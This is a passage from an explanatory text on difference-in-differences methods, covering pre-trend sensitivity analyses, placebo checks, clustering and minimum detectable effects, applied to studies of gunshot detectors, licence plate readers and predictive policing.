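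Dette and Schumann applied their tests to data from Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of police guards and car theft in Buenos Aires. They concluded that the estimated effects might reflect differences in trend that the usual tests could not detect.

*Nothing to see here?* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) recommends reporting a second estimate from a model that allows a more complicated difference in trends than the analyst thinks exists, and checking that the two estimates are close. They applied this to the US rule that lets young adults stay on their parents' health insurance, and found that the gains in coverage may have been smaller than earlier studies estimated.

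Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, fix the largest acceptable pre-trend in advance. If the observed pre-trend exceeds it, they report no effect estimate. Otherwise, they widen the confidence interval to allow for a later divergence as large as the earlier one. In a study of a Vietnamese pilot that abolished district councils, two outcomes had pre-trends within the limit, and their widened intervals included zero. The third outcome, whether a place had an agricultural extension centre, had a pre-trend above the limit, so they gave no estimate.

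### How bad the divergence would have to be

The analyst can also ask how far parallel trends could fail before the conclusion changed, rather than make a pass-or-fail decision. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) assumes that the extra divergence in each period after adoption is at most M times the largest period-to-period divergence before adoption. The analyst then reports the range of effects for each of several values of M.

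In the plot above, the earlier estimates changed by −1, +0.8 and −0.3 from one period to the next, so the largest divergence was 1. With M = 1, the groups could drift apart by 1 in the first period of use and by another 1 in the second:

| M | Effect in first period | Effect in second period | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | −2 | −10 | −6 |
| 1 | −3 to −1 | −12 to −8 | −7.5 to −4.5 |
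| 2 | −4 to 0 | −14 to −6 | −9 to −3 |
| 5 | −7 to +3 | −20 to 0 | −13.5 to +1.5 |

The first effect could be zero if the later divergence was twice as large as the worst earlier one, while the second could be zero only if the later divergence was five times as large. If the estimates were equal, the later estimate would be more fragile, because divergence can accumulate.

These ranges leave out sampling error. The earlier divergences are estimates, so Rambachan and Roth's method, implemented in their R package HonestDiD, widens the ranges to allow for noise both before and after adoption. *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez 2026) works through an example with the 2014 expansion of Medicaid. The finding that the expansion raised insurance coverage holds until the divergence after adoption reaches 1.5 to 2 times the largest one before it. The data easily pass the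 pre-trend test, with a p-value of 0.52, but that test does not measure how much divergence the finding can withstand.

Rambachan and Roth also offer a rule for slow, steady drifts. It limits how much the slope of the divergence can change from one period to the next. Suppose adopters' thefts had been falling by 1 per period relative to the comparison group. If that drift continued at the same rate, it would account for 1 of the 2 prevented thefts in the first period and 2 of the 10 in the second, leaving effects of −1 and −8. If the slope could change by up to 0.5 each period, the effect would be between −1.5 and −0.5 in the first period and between −9.5 and −6.5 in the second.

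The choice between the rules should depend on why jurisdictions bought the system. In the earlier example, a city bought a useless system after thefts spiked from 100 to 130, and the estimated effect was −30. Extending that rise predicts 160 thefts, so the slope rule with no change in slope allowed moves the estimate to −60, further from the true effect of zero. The first rule, with M = 1, gives a range of −60 to 0, which includes the true effect.

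### One sensitivity analysis per cohort

In a staggered rollout, analysts usually apply these methods to estimates averaged across cohorts, and the average can hide offsetting drifts. Suppose two cohorts are equally large and, before adoption, thefts relative to the comparison group were falling by 3 a year in the early cohort and rising by 3 a year in the late one. The averaged plot is flat, so even a large M allows for no divergence. If only the early cohort has a second year of use in the data, that year's estimate contains a spurious fall of 6 thefts.

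*Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from the data that Callaway and Sant'Anna used to study minimum wages. The last cohort to raise its minimum wage supplies 64% to 100% of the weight in the earlier estimates and drops out after its first year. The estimates for the third and fourth years come only from the first cohort. A reader who trusts those estimates because the earlier ones look flat is mostly relying on trends in different places.

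Liu limits the divergence separately for each cohort, comparing that cohort with the jurisdictions that did not yet have the system when it adopted. This keeps the comparison group the same before and after adoption. In simulations where cohorts drifted differently, the cohort method's intervals were reliable, but intervals from averaged estimates missed the true effect far too often.

The cohort method also has drawbacks. Its intervals tend to be wider because the noise in each cohort's history no longer averages out, and it works poorly for cohorts with few jurisdictions. If the cohorts' earlier divergences look similar and each cohort is small relative to the group of jurisdictions that have not yet adopted, the averaged analysis is usually better. Plotting each cohort separately is worthwhile either way.

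### When earlier trends are a poor guide

All of these limits assume that the past indicates how badly trends could diverge later. Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, describes a case where the limits fail. Suppose adopters and comparison cities both had 100 thefts a month for years. After adoption, the adopters stay at 100 and the comparison cities rise to 110. The estimate is −10, and because the trends had not diverged before adoption, the range is exactly −10 for every M. Yet thefts in the adopting cities did not change, so the estimated effect depends entirely on assuming that whatever raised thefts in the comparison cities would also have raised them in the adopting cities.

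Leavitt compares two predictions of what adopters would have done: the comparison group's change over the same period (+10 here) and the adopters' own change in earlier periods (0). Using the gap of 10 as the limit on divergence gives a range of −20 to 0 for the effect. This limit can be too strict, because a comparison group is meant to capture changes that the adopters' past could not predict. In 2020, when homicides jumped nationwide, the comparison group's change would have been the better prediction. The gap is still worth reporting, because it shows when the evidence for a system depends on crime rising elsewhere.

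Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, ask instead what kind of hidden factor could explain a result. Their example is the last cohort in the minimum-wage data. After adjustment for county characteristics, higher minimum wages appear to have cut teenage employment in these counties by 3.66%. But it had already fallen by 3.8% relative to other counties in the year before the increase. One more year of the same divergence would explain the whole effect.

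A hidden factor biases the estimate only if it is related both to which places adopted and to how the outcome would have changed, and if those two relationships line up. Wang and colleagues express the bias as a product of these parts and a scaling factor. Adjusting for the counties' observed characteristics moved the estimate by 0.89 percentage points:

0.0089 = 0.194 (alignment) × 0.117 (link to trends) × 2.548 (link to adoption) × 0.154 (scale)

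The adopting counties differed a lot from the others, but those differences predicted little about employment trends, and the characteristics that differed most were generally not the ones that best predicted the trends. If the two had matched perfectly, the same characteristics would have moved the estimate by about 4.6 points, more than the whole effect. An evaluator can use the formula to judge whether a hidden factor, such as a police chief's energy, could plausibly be as strong as the characteristics in the data. It also works with only one period before adoption, when there is no pre-trend to examine.

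### Placebo dates and placebo outcomes

A placebo check applies the same method where the true effect should be zero. To test a placebo date, the analyst pretends that every adopter started two years earlier, drops all data from the real adoption date onwards and runs the same estimator. An apparent effect points to a problem with the comparison or to people reacting before the system arrived. As with a pre-trend test, a null result means little if the data are noisy.

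With a long history, the analyst can use every earlier period as a placebo. In *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, de Chaisemartin (2026) ranks the change at adoption among all the earlier period-to-period changes, each measured relative to the comparison group. Suppose a city has 19 earlier quarterly changes, and the change at adoption is larger in size than any of them. If adoption had no effect, the chance of that would be one in 20. This method works with a single adopter and does not need parallel trends, but it requires the typical size of shocks to stay the same over time. If the earlier periods were calm, a large shock in a turbulent year like 2020 would look like an effect.

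A placebo outcome is one that the system should not affect but that other possible causes of the measured change would. For a gunshot detector, shoplifting could serve as one. If shootings fall by 10% relative to comparison cities and shoplifting falls by 8%, something else, perhaps more patrols or a change in reporting, is probably affecting both. If shoplifting doesn't change, the analyst can rule out only causes that would have changed it. A new unit that investigates shootings would not affect shoplifting but could still account for the entire 10% fall in shootings.

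Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, use such a variable to correct the estimate. In simplified form, suppose that before adoption, a 1% relative fall in burglary usually came with a 2% relative fall in shootings because both responded to the same local conditions. If burglary falls by 3% after adoption, those conditions account for 6 points of the 10% fall in shootings, leaving 4 points attributable to the detector. The correction works only if the detector has no effect on burglary.

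### Clustering by jurisdiction

A city with high theft in March usually has high theft in April, so 36 monthly figures from one city contain much less information than 36 independent ones. If the correlation between any two months is 0.3, the 36 months carry as much information as about 3 independent ones, since 36 ÷ (1 + 35 × 0.3) = 3.1. An analyst who ignores this will report a standard error less than a third of the correct size.

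The usual solution is to cluster standard errors by jurisdiction. This method estimates uncertainty from how much the changes differ between jurisdictions, and it allows for any correlation between months within a jurisdiction. The right unit for clustering is usually the one that made the decision to adopt. If a state bought the system for all its cities on one date, the standard errors should usually be clustered by state, because the purchase is closer to one adoption than to many.

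Clustered standard errors rely on having many adopters as well as many comparisons. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated studies of a treatment with no effect, with 100 comparison units and a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time:

| Adopters | False positives | True variance ÷ average estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98.7 |
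| 2 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 15% | 1.3 |

With one adopter, the regression fits that city's change exactly. This leaves no residual for estimating how much the city's crime varies by chance, so the standard error formula counts that variation as zero. More comparison cities don't help, because the missing information is about the adopter. A staggered study with 50 adopters can have the same problem if they belong to 15 cohorts, because each cohort-period effect then rests on three or four cities.

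Alvarez and colleagues review methods for this situation, all of which need extra assumptions. One method ranks the adopter's change among the comparison cities' changes. If its fall in crime is the largest of 40, the p-value is 1 in 40, provided that crime is as volatile there as in the comparison cities. That is doubtful when a small town is compared with large cities. Another method, used by de Chaisemartin, ranks the change against changes in the adopter's own history.

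A third method uses only the adopters' separate estimates and flips their signs in every possible combination. With six adopters there are 64 combinations, and if thefts fell in all six, only 2 of the 64 give an average as far from zero as the actual one, for a p-value of about 3%. With five adopters, the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 32, or about 6%, so this method needs at least six to reach the usual 5% threshold. If several methods seem reasonable, the analyst can report the largest p-value among them, which is cautious as long as at least one method is valid.

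### A comparison with two or three clinicians

The number of people or places in each cell of a comparison can matter more than the size of the dataset. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. They had 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments in one Virginia health system. One of their checks was a difference-in-differences in the hours between the decision to admit or discharge a patient and the finished note:

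| | Before the main rollout | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with the software | 19.06 (2–3 clinicians, 205 notes) | 21.31 (166 clinicians) | +2.25 |
| Notes without it | 27.67 (248 clinicians, 248,634 notes) | 24.86 (179 clinicians) | −2.81 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +5.06 |

The software delayed notes by an estimated five hours, but the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.337). Kashiouris and colleagues acknowledge that two or three clinicians are too few to detect a realistic difference. Standard errors clustered by clinician are also unreliable with so few clinicians, so the p-value means little.

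The +5.06 cannot be the effect of getting the software, because the two or three clinicians in the top left cell were pilot users who already had it. It means the gap between notes with and without the software narrowed once 166 clinicians were using it, perhaps because the pilot users were unusually fast. A sounder comparison would follow the 166 clinicians from before they had access. The health system also introduced a new note template at the same time as the software. The study's table lists 880,063 notes for the bottom right cell, more than the study's total, so at least one of the counts is wrong.

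Comparing each clinician's own notes with and without the software is more informative here. Among 164 clinicians, editing took a median of 0.17 minutes longer with the software, with an interval from 1 minute shorter to 1.55 minutes longer. This is fairly good evidence that the software doesn't save much editing time, although clinicians chose which notes to use it for.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

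For crime counts, a rough calculation before the study shows what it could find. Suppose chance alone makes the counts vary, as it would if each crime happened independently. In Wheeler, in *Poisson designs and Minimum Detectable Effects*, the standard error of a comparison between two counts, on the log scale, is the square root of the sum of 1 ÷ each count. A difference-in-differences has four counts (adopters and comparisons, before and after), so

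standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

With 100 events in each cell, the standard error is √0.04, or 0.2. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 for the 80%). That is 0.56 on the log scale, and e^−0.56 is 0.57, so the smallest fall the study can reliably detect is 43%. Wheeler's rule of thumb uses 2 standard errors, which gives only about a 50% chance of detection.

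| Events in each of the four cells | Smallest fall detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 25 | 67% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 400 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 2,800 | 10% |

Splitting the year into weeks or days does not improve these figures, because precision depends on the total number of events. Wheeler fits one model to 40 separate counts and another to their two totals, and gets identical estimates and standard errors.

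Adding comparison cities improves precision only up to a limit. If the adopter has 100 events before adoption and 100 after, even an unlimited comparison group only reduces the standard error to √(2/100), and the smallest detectable fall is 33%. Also giving the adopter a much longer baseline lowers this to 24%. To detect a smaller fall, the analyst has to wait for more events or add adopters.

Crime counts vary more than chance alone implies, because one gang or one hot summer can cause many incidents. If the variance is twice what chance would produce, detecting a 10% fall takes about 5,600 events per cell instead of 2,800. Some variation does not shrink as the count grows. Suppose a city's thefts typically change by 10% relative to other cities for reasons unrelated to the system. The smallest detectable fall is then 24% with one adopter, even if that city has a million thefts, and about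 5% with 25 such adopters. Missing reports reduce precision further.

### "No significant effect" on homicide

Homicide is the outcome people care about most and one of the hardest to study in a single city. If a study compares a city that has 50 homicides a year with a similar city, using one year of data before adoption and one year after, the standard error on the log scale is √(4/50), or 0.28. The study can then reliably detect only a fall of about 55% or more.

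If the system really prevents 10% of homicides, or 5 deaths a year, the study has only about a 7% chance of finding a significant effect. Even if the estimate were exactly right, its 95% interval would run from a 48% fall in homicides to a 57% rise. A mayor might read a non-significant result as evidence that the system fails, but the study would provide almost no evidence either way.

A significant result from the same study would also be misleading, because the estimated fall would have to exceed 42% to reach significance, more than four times the true effect. Small studies that find a significant benefit therefore tend to overestimate it, even when the system works and the analysis is honest.

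A null result is strong evidence only when the interval excludes any effect worth having. The Bogotá policing experiment came close to meeting this standard for total crime, because it could rule out a reduction of more than 2%. A city with 50 homicides a year would need 56 years of data before adoption and 56 years after to reach 2,800 homicides per cell. If chance were the only source of variation, a study of 56 such adopting cities and 56 comparison cities could reach that number with one year of data on each side.

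## Gunshot detection and plate readers

Cities have bought gunshot detectors and fixed plate readers at different times, and researchers have studied both with newer methods designed for staggered adoption. Most of the detailed work on gunshot detection comes from Chicago, which has good records but only 12 adopting districts. The main plate-reader study covers 216 agencies, but the timing of its results is harder to interpret.

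### Shootings in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection system used in more than 150 cities. Company reviewers check possible gunfire before alerting the police. Chicago tried the system on about 3 square miles in September 2012. Between February 2017 and May 2018, the city extended it in ten phases to 12 police districts, which cover about 60% of Chicago's area.

Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, compared monthly counts from 2008 to 2019 in districts with the system and districts that did not have it yet or never got it. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and counted each district as an adopter from the first full month after installation. Their outcomes include fatal and non-fatal shootings, which the police usually learn about with or without a sensor. These are their estimates for the ten later phases:

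| Outcome | Estimated change per district per month | 95% interval | Average per covered district per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal shootings | +1.8 | −0.9 to +4.5 | 3 |
| Non-fatal shootings | −1.0 | −12.1 to +10.2 | 26 |
| Other gun crimes | +0.8 | −12.3 to +14.0 | 44 |
| Calls about gunfire | −20.8 | −89.2 to +47.6 | 116 |
| Guns recovered | +16.6 | +1.2 to +32.1 | |

The averages in the last column are the covered area's totals for February 2017 to December 2019, divided by 12 districts and 35 months.

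Connealy and colleagues conclude that the system had no effect on gun violence. They found no sign of a benefit, but their intervals are too wide to rule out a large one. The interval for fatal shootings runs from 28% fewer to two and a half times as many, and the interval for non-fatal shootings runs from 46% fewer to 39% more.

The uncertainty is easy to overlook because the researchers treat each estimate as a total for the whole period after adoption, which makes the estimated increase of 1.8 fatal shootings a rise of only 1.5%. The estimate must be a monthly figure, because its standard error of 1.4 is too small for a total. A covered district had about 106 fatal shootings over the 35 months, and chance alone would typically move such a total by about 10.

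Including the 2012 pilot narrows the interval for fatal shootings to between −0.7 and +2.5. However, the average behind that interval gives every length of use equal weight. By the end of 2019, the pilot areas had used the system for 87 months, and no other district had used it for more than 34. About 60% of the weight therefore falls on lengths of use observed only in the pilot areas, which cover 1.4% of the city's land.

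The likely biases would make the detectors look more effective than they are, which makes the lack of a visible benefit more informative. Gun violence in Chicago rose sharply in 2016, and the city equipped its most violent districts first, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024). Regression to the mean in those districts, or an equal percentage fall across the city, would therefore look like an effect of the detectors. Connealy and colleagues adjusted for earlier crime, which should remove part of the problem, and still found no fall.

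Their results for single phases are much less reliable. Of the 55 estimates (5 outcomes for each of 11 phases), 19 are statistically significant, compared with about 3 expected by chance if the system had no effect. But the results conflict. Phase 3 had significantly more fatal shootings and significantly fewer non-fatal ones, while phases 7, 8 and 11 had more non-fatal shootings. Most phases added only one or two districts, and standard errors are usually far too small with so few adopters, so many of these results are probably noise.

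The only clear gain is an increase in guns recovered. This is an intermediate result, and it is plausible because officers go to more places where someone has just fired a gun. Connealy and colleagues caution that the increase may also reflect a wider campaign against illegal guns. Two phases had especially large increases, but recoveries fell by 39 a month in phase 9.

### Response times for other emergencies

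An alert takes up officers' time whether or not they find anything. Topper and Ferrazares calculate that Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. Each alert took about 20 minutes on the scene and occupied more than three officers on average, for a total of about 75 officer-hours a day. The number of gunfire reports that required a rapid response roughly doubled.

To see what this did to other work, Topper and Ferrazares studied 911 calls from 2016 to 2022 in all 22 districts, 12 of which received the system. They focused on the top priority, which covers immediate threats to life or property:

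| Outcome for top-priority 911 calls | Estimated effect of the system |
|---|---|
| Time until a dispatcher assigns an officer | About 1 minute longer (23%) |
| Time until an officer arrives | About 2 minutes longer (13%) |
| Chance that the call leads to an arrest | 9% lower |

The results for dispatch times are the most reliable of these because the records are complete. Officers' arrival times are missing for about 45% of calls, probably because officers forget to report them. If officers became more or less likely to report them once the system was in place, the estimate for arrival times could be wrong.

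Several findings support the explanation that officers were busier. The delays were larger on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts. Responses to calls of the next priority also slowed, so dispatchers were not just reordering calls. Dispatchers rarely send officers to another district, so the extra work in covered districts probably did not slow responses in the comparison districts much.

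The comparison still has two weaknesses. Installations ended in May 2018, so for more than four years the same 12 covered districts are compared with the same 10 uncovered ones, through a pandemic and a national jump in homicide. If staff shortages hit the violent districts harder in those years, the estimated delay would include the effect of those shortages. The city also opened real-time crime centres around the time it installed the detectors. Topper and Ferrazares got similar results with several estimators, but changing the estimator does not solve either problem.

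The timing of the rollout is fairly well documented. Topper and Ferrazares obtained activation dates through public-records requests and found no ShotSpotter dispatches before those dates. They treat the 2012 pilot as too small to count, and their results held when they left out one district at a time.

Chicago's mayor announced in February 2024 that the city would cancel the system and begin phasing it out that September. The phase-out allows a second test. If alerts caused the delays, dispatch times in the 12 districts should have fallen relative to the other 10 once the alerts stopped.

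### Solving shootings

Police who reach a shooting sooner may find more witnesses and shell casings, so detectors could help solve shootings even if they don't prevent any. *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology* (Piza, Connealy and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect on clearance of fatal and non-fatal shootings in Chicago from detectors, video cameras or the two together.

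The clearance rate is a better outcome for shootings than for vehicle theft, because detectors have little influence on the number of recorded shooting victims. But the comparison is weaker than a staggered one. Piza and colleagues weighted the control group until its recorded characteristics closely resembled those of the group with the technology. This does not remove unrecorded differences, such as how willing witnesses are to talk.

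Connealy and colleagues cite a study of Kansas City, Missouri, in which gunshot detectors did not improve clearance rates for gun violence either. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun-related arrests or clearances across Chicago.

### The case for gunshot detection

The best argument for gunshot detectors is that most gunfire goes unreported. Topper and Ferrazares cite an estimate that residents report only 12% of it. A system that alerts police to much of the rest could lead them to victims, evidence and active shooters they would otherwise miss. Research summarised by Connealy and colleagues links detectors to faster responses to gunfire and more ballistic evidence.

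Evidence on crime is harder to read. Connealy and colleagues found nine earlier evaluations of whether detectors prevent it:

| Place | Calls about gunfire | Gun crime |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | 45% fewer | 46% fewer aggravated assaults with a gun |
| Winston-Salem, North Carolina | | 24% less violent gun crime |
| St Louis (two studies) | About 30% fewer in the later study | No reduction |
| Kansas City, Missouri | 22% fewer | No change in shootings, gun assaults or gun robberies |
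| Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond | More calls about shootings | Up in Denver, perhaps down in Richmond, no change in Milwaukee |
| Wilmington, Delaware (with cameras) | | More homicides and non-fatal shootings |
| Hampton and Newport News, Virginia | | No effect within five months |
| 68 large metropolitan counties | | No significant difference in gun homicides |

Gunshot sensors may reduce calls about gunfire without reducing gunfire, because residents who know about the sensors have less reason to call. This could explain why calls fell in St Louis and Kansas City while crimes with confirmed victims did not.

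The county study is weak evidence against the technology. It lacked data on which areas the sensors covered, so its outcome includes many places without sensors, which dilutes any effect.

The Cincinnati and Winston-Salem results are the strongest evidence for gunshot detectors because they concern crimes with victims. But a 46% fall would be surprisingly large for a system that alerts police only after someone has fired. The sensors are also hidden, so unlike visible cameras they give would-be shooters little warning. Cities tend to install them where gunfire is worst, so regression to the mean could account for part of the fall.

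The effect may also really differ between cities. The systems in Cincinnati and Winston-Salem covered small areas with concentrated gunfire, whereas Chicago's covered 60% of the city and its officers fell behind on other calls. Alerts may help mainly where police have time to act on them. Topper and Ferrazares advise cities that buy such a system to add officers or reduce officers' other duties.

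### Medical response

An alert could get help sooner to a person shot where nobody calls 911. If that saved many lives, some fatal shootings would become non-fatal ones. In Chicago, neither count changed significantly, but the data are too imprecise to show whether alerts saved lives. With about three fatal shootings per district per month, saving one victim in ten would lower the count by 0.3, which is within the interval of −0.9 to +4.5.

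The same alerts may delay care for other people. Topper and Ferrazares found that police dispatches to medical emergencies took nearly a minute longer after a district received ShotSpotter. Ambulance crews in Chicago have to wait for the police when a scene may be dangerous, so slower dispatches can delay treatment. An evaluation that follows only gunshot victims would miss any such harm. A fuller one would also record survival and time to treatment for everyone whose emergency involves both police and an ambulance.

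### Plate readers in 216 agencies

Fixed plate readers spread much more widely, and the main study is national. Mourtgos and Adams (2026), two criminologists and former police officers, combined monthly crime reports to the FBI with the dates when agencies activated their first Flock Safety camera. Flock Safety supplied the dates but says it neither funded the work nor influenced the findings. *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (West, 2026) describes the results in detail. West works for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for limits on plate readers.

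The 216 adopters started between 2017 and 2023, and 168 of them have data from both before and after activation. The comparison group consists of agencies in the same population range that never had the cameras or did not have them yet, about 1,800 according to Mourtgos and Adams in City Journal. This avoids forbidden comparisons, in which agencies that already have cameras serve as controls. The estimates cover the first 12 months, during which the median agency went from 6 cameras to 23, so they apply to a network that was still growing.

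| Outcome | Estimated change | Before activation, relative to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | −11% | Already falling for four months |
| Vehicle thefts relative to other property crime | −5.2% | Similar trends |
| Share of vehicle thefts cleared by arrest | +15.9% | Already rising for three months |

Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge the early rise in arrests. West found a similar problem with thefts, which were already significantly lower among adopters, relative to the comparison group, in each of the last four months before activation. The paper gives month-by-month results after activation for the other two outcomes but not for the number of thefts, so a reader cannot see whether the fall sped up when the cameras were activated.

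The early movement may have occurred because departments ran pilot cameras first or because the recorded dates are late. In either case, the baseline already contains part of the cameras' effect and the 11% is too low. If departments instead bought cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, the 11% includes the effect of the rest of the campaign and is too high. Mourtgos and Adams say that, for the arrest figures, they cannot distinguish these explanations using their data.

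The 5.2% figure is more credible because adopters and comparison agencies had moved together on that measure. Dividing by other property crime removes anything that affects all property crime alike, such as a change in how many victims report crimes. If both estimates weight agencies the same way, other property crime fell by about 6% (0.89 ÷ 0.948 = 0.94). More than half of the fall in vehicle theft would then have come with a general fall in property crime. According to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, the estimated change in other property crime was not statistically significant.

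If plate readers also help catch burglars, the ratio understates their benefit. The ratio doesn't control for causes that affect only car theft, such as a new auto-theft unit or the wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts, which reached different places at different times.

### Whose thefts fell

West reports, in a passage quoted in Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026), that the 11% effect appears only when agencies with more theft to begin with get more weight. The change in thefts is not statistically significant when agencies are weighted equally or by population.

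Giving more weight to places with more theft is reasonable for estimating what share of all thefts the cameras prevented, but it may also increase the error from regression to the mean. The equally weighted result doesn't prove that the cameras had no effect, because percentage changes in small agencies are very noisy.

The adoption dates come from one supplier, and some comparison agencies have likely bought plate readers from another. These hidden adopters probably bias the estimate in the opposite direction, so the direction of the total error is unclear. A buyer could reasonably treat 5% as a cautious estimate and 11% as an optimistic one, though the true effect could fall outside that range.

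### Arrests and recovered cars

Much of the 15.9% rise in clearance may come from the drop in thefts rather than from more arrests. If the clearance rate is arrests divided by thefts, as West describes it, and thefts fell by 11%, then arrests rose by about 3% (1.159 × 0.89 = 1.03), again assuming the same weights for both estimates. Even the full 15.9% is modest in absolute terms. Police nationally cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 15.9% rise would take that to 9.5%.

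Among stolen cars that the police or owners recovered, the median recovery came 0.28 days (just under seven hours) sooner. Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable improvement across all stolen cars, including those that nobody found. They think this is because a camera leads to a recovery only if the car passes it, the plate is readable and on the list of stolen vehicles, and an officer is free to respond. Owners find many cars themselves, and others turn up abandoned or crashed.

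Since arrests rose only slightly and recoveries did not rise, most of any real reduction in theft would have to come from deterring thieves who see or hear about the cameras. In that case, some thefts may have moved to a neighbouring town, as happened with LoJack in Mexico.

### Readers on patrol cars

The two older randomised trials tested a different use of the technology. Lum and colleagues sent patrol cars with readers to places with frequent vehicle theft in two adjacent jurisdictions and found no detectable effect on theft. *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* describes the other trial, in Mesa. According to Carr's *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*, the researchers chose routes that thieves often took after stealing a car, randomly assigned a special auto-theft unit to some of them, and randomised whether the unit used readers or checked plates by hand.

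According to *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), officers with plate readers checked eight times as many plates as officers who checked by hand, found more stolen cars, and made more arrests. But only the routes with manual checks had less theft than ordinary patrol routes two weeks later. The readers improved the intermediate results without reducing theft, so an evaluator who measured only arrests would have recommended them over manual checks.

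The US Justice Department's evidence database, CrimeSolutions, rates plate readers "Ineffective", citing no significant effects on vehicle theft or crime in general. The rating rests on at least one randomised trial, and the randomised trials used readers on patrol cars, so it is poor guidance for a city considering fixed cameras.

Fixed cameras might deter theft where patrols with readers did not, because they operate all day and patrol visits are short. The visits lasted 15 to 30 minutes in one later experiment, *Do license plate readers enhance initial and residual deterrent*. But selection could also explain some of the gap between no effect and 11%, since the trials assigned patrols randomly, while the agencies in the national study chose when to buy. No study has randomly assigned fixed cameras to test this.

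### Other fixed networks

Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied a network of nearly 100 fixed readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. They used survival analysis, which models how long each case stays open and can include unsolved cases. Clearances for vehicle theft and robbery improved after the readers were installed, especially where they were concentrated. The improvements were no longer statistically significant after Koper and Lum adjusted for other differences between cases. Other factors may also have raised clearances, and Reason Foundation notes that the city ran a crime centre and many ordinary cameras at the same time.

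Both fixed-camera studies found better clearance rates, but the cameras may not have caused the improvement. Their theft results do not directly contradict each other, because Koper and Lum studied how cases ended, while the national study found a fall in the number of thefts.

Atlantic City has a more complete network. The city is on a barrier island, and its police put fixed readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos, in *An evaluation of a major expansion in automated license plate readers*, found fewer shootings, vehicle thefts and property crimes afterwards, but no fall in violent crime overall. They had no comparison city, and the police began another anti-crime programme in the same month. The fall in vehicle theft is the hardest to dismiss because, as Reason Foundation points out, vehicle theft did not share in the national decline in crime over that period, but the other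 programme could still have caused it.

Police in Buffalo, New York, combined plate readers with roadblocks at new locations every day for two months. *A Quasi-Experimental Evaluation Using Roadblocks and Automatic License Plate Readers* (Wheeler, 2016) matched these places with others that had similar crime beforehand. According to Reason Foundation, a simple comparison suggested that violent crime fell, but a seasonally adjusted analysis suggested that it rose. The study also cannot separate the effect of the readers from that of the roadblocks.

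A larger independent study could have tested the national result. By June 2022, 93 agencies in 27 states had agreed to join the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers*, which was to examine crime, investigations and costs at agencies with fixed cameras. The institute lists the project as completed in June 2024 but lists no publications from it.

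## Predictive policing, facial recognition, crime centres and report writing

Predictive policing, facial recognition, crime centres and report-writing tools mostly process information that the police already hold, such as crime records, photographs, camera footage and body-camera audio, whereas gunshot detectors and plate readers collect new information. Offenders rarely see these systems at work, so nearly all of the benefit has to come from how the output changes what officers do.

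### Patrol boxes

PredPol was one of the first companies to sell predictive policing software in the United States. Its program divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and gives officers a map of the riskiest ones for each shift. The claimed benefit is that patrols prevent more crime there than they would elsewhere. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, gives the published formula for the risk in box i at time t:

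λᵢₜ = μᵢ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tₙ))

Here μᵢ is the box's long-run crime rate. The sum runs over the box's past crimes, tₙ is the time of each one, and θ and ω set how much a crime raises the risk and how quickly the increase fades. Recent crimes count most, so the software tends to flag boxes where crime has recently been unusually high. Crime in those boxes would usually fall again even without a patrol, because of regression to the mean.

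The early evidence on predictive policing is hard to trust. According to *Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019), police in Santa Cruz, California, first tried PredPol's software for six months in 2011, after an unprecedented crime wave. Crime seemed to fall, but the trial began without a control group. In a British pilot, burglary fell by 26% in one ward of Greater Manchester and by 9% across the city, but this difference of 17 percentage points comes from a single adopter.

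PredPol's own researchers then ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles (Mohler and colleagues, 2015), comparing the software's boxes with places chosen by human crime analysts. The software predicted crime 1.4 to 2.2 times as well as the analysts, according to Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*. There was also some evidence that an extra minute of patrol prevented more crime in the software's boxes, but Mastrobuoni points out that this part was not experimental. The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence about prediction than about crime prevention.

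Jabri studied crime itself, using a change in PredPol's settings in a large American jurisdiction that she does not name. The jurisdiction received 24 PredPol boxes per district for each day shift. On 20 November 2019, the list of crimes used to generate the boxes changed to include burglaries of homes and businesses. Officers saw only the new boxes, under the same label as before, but the software kept calculating boxes under the old settings in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that the old settings would have flagged but no officer received with boxes that officers had received before the change.

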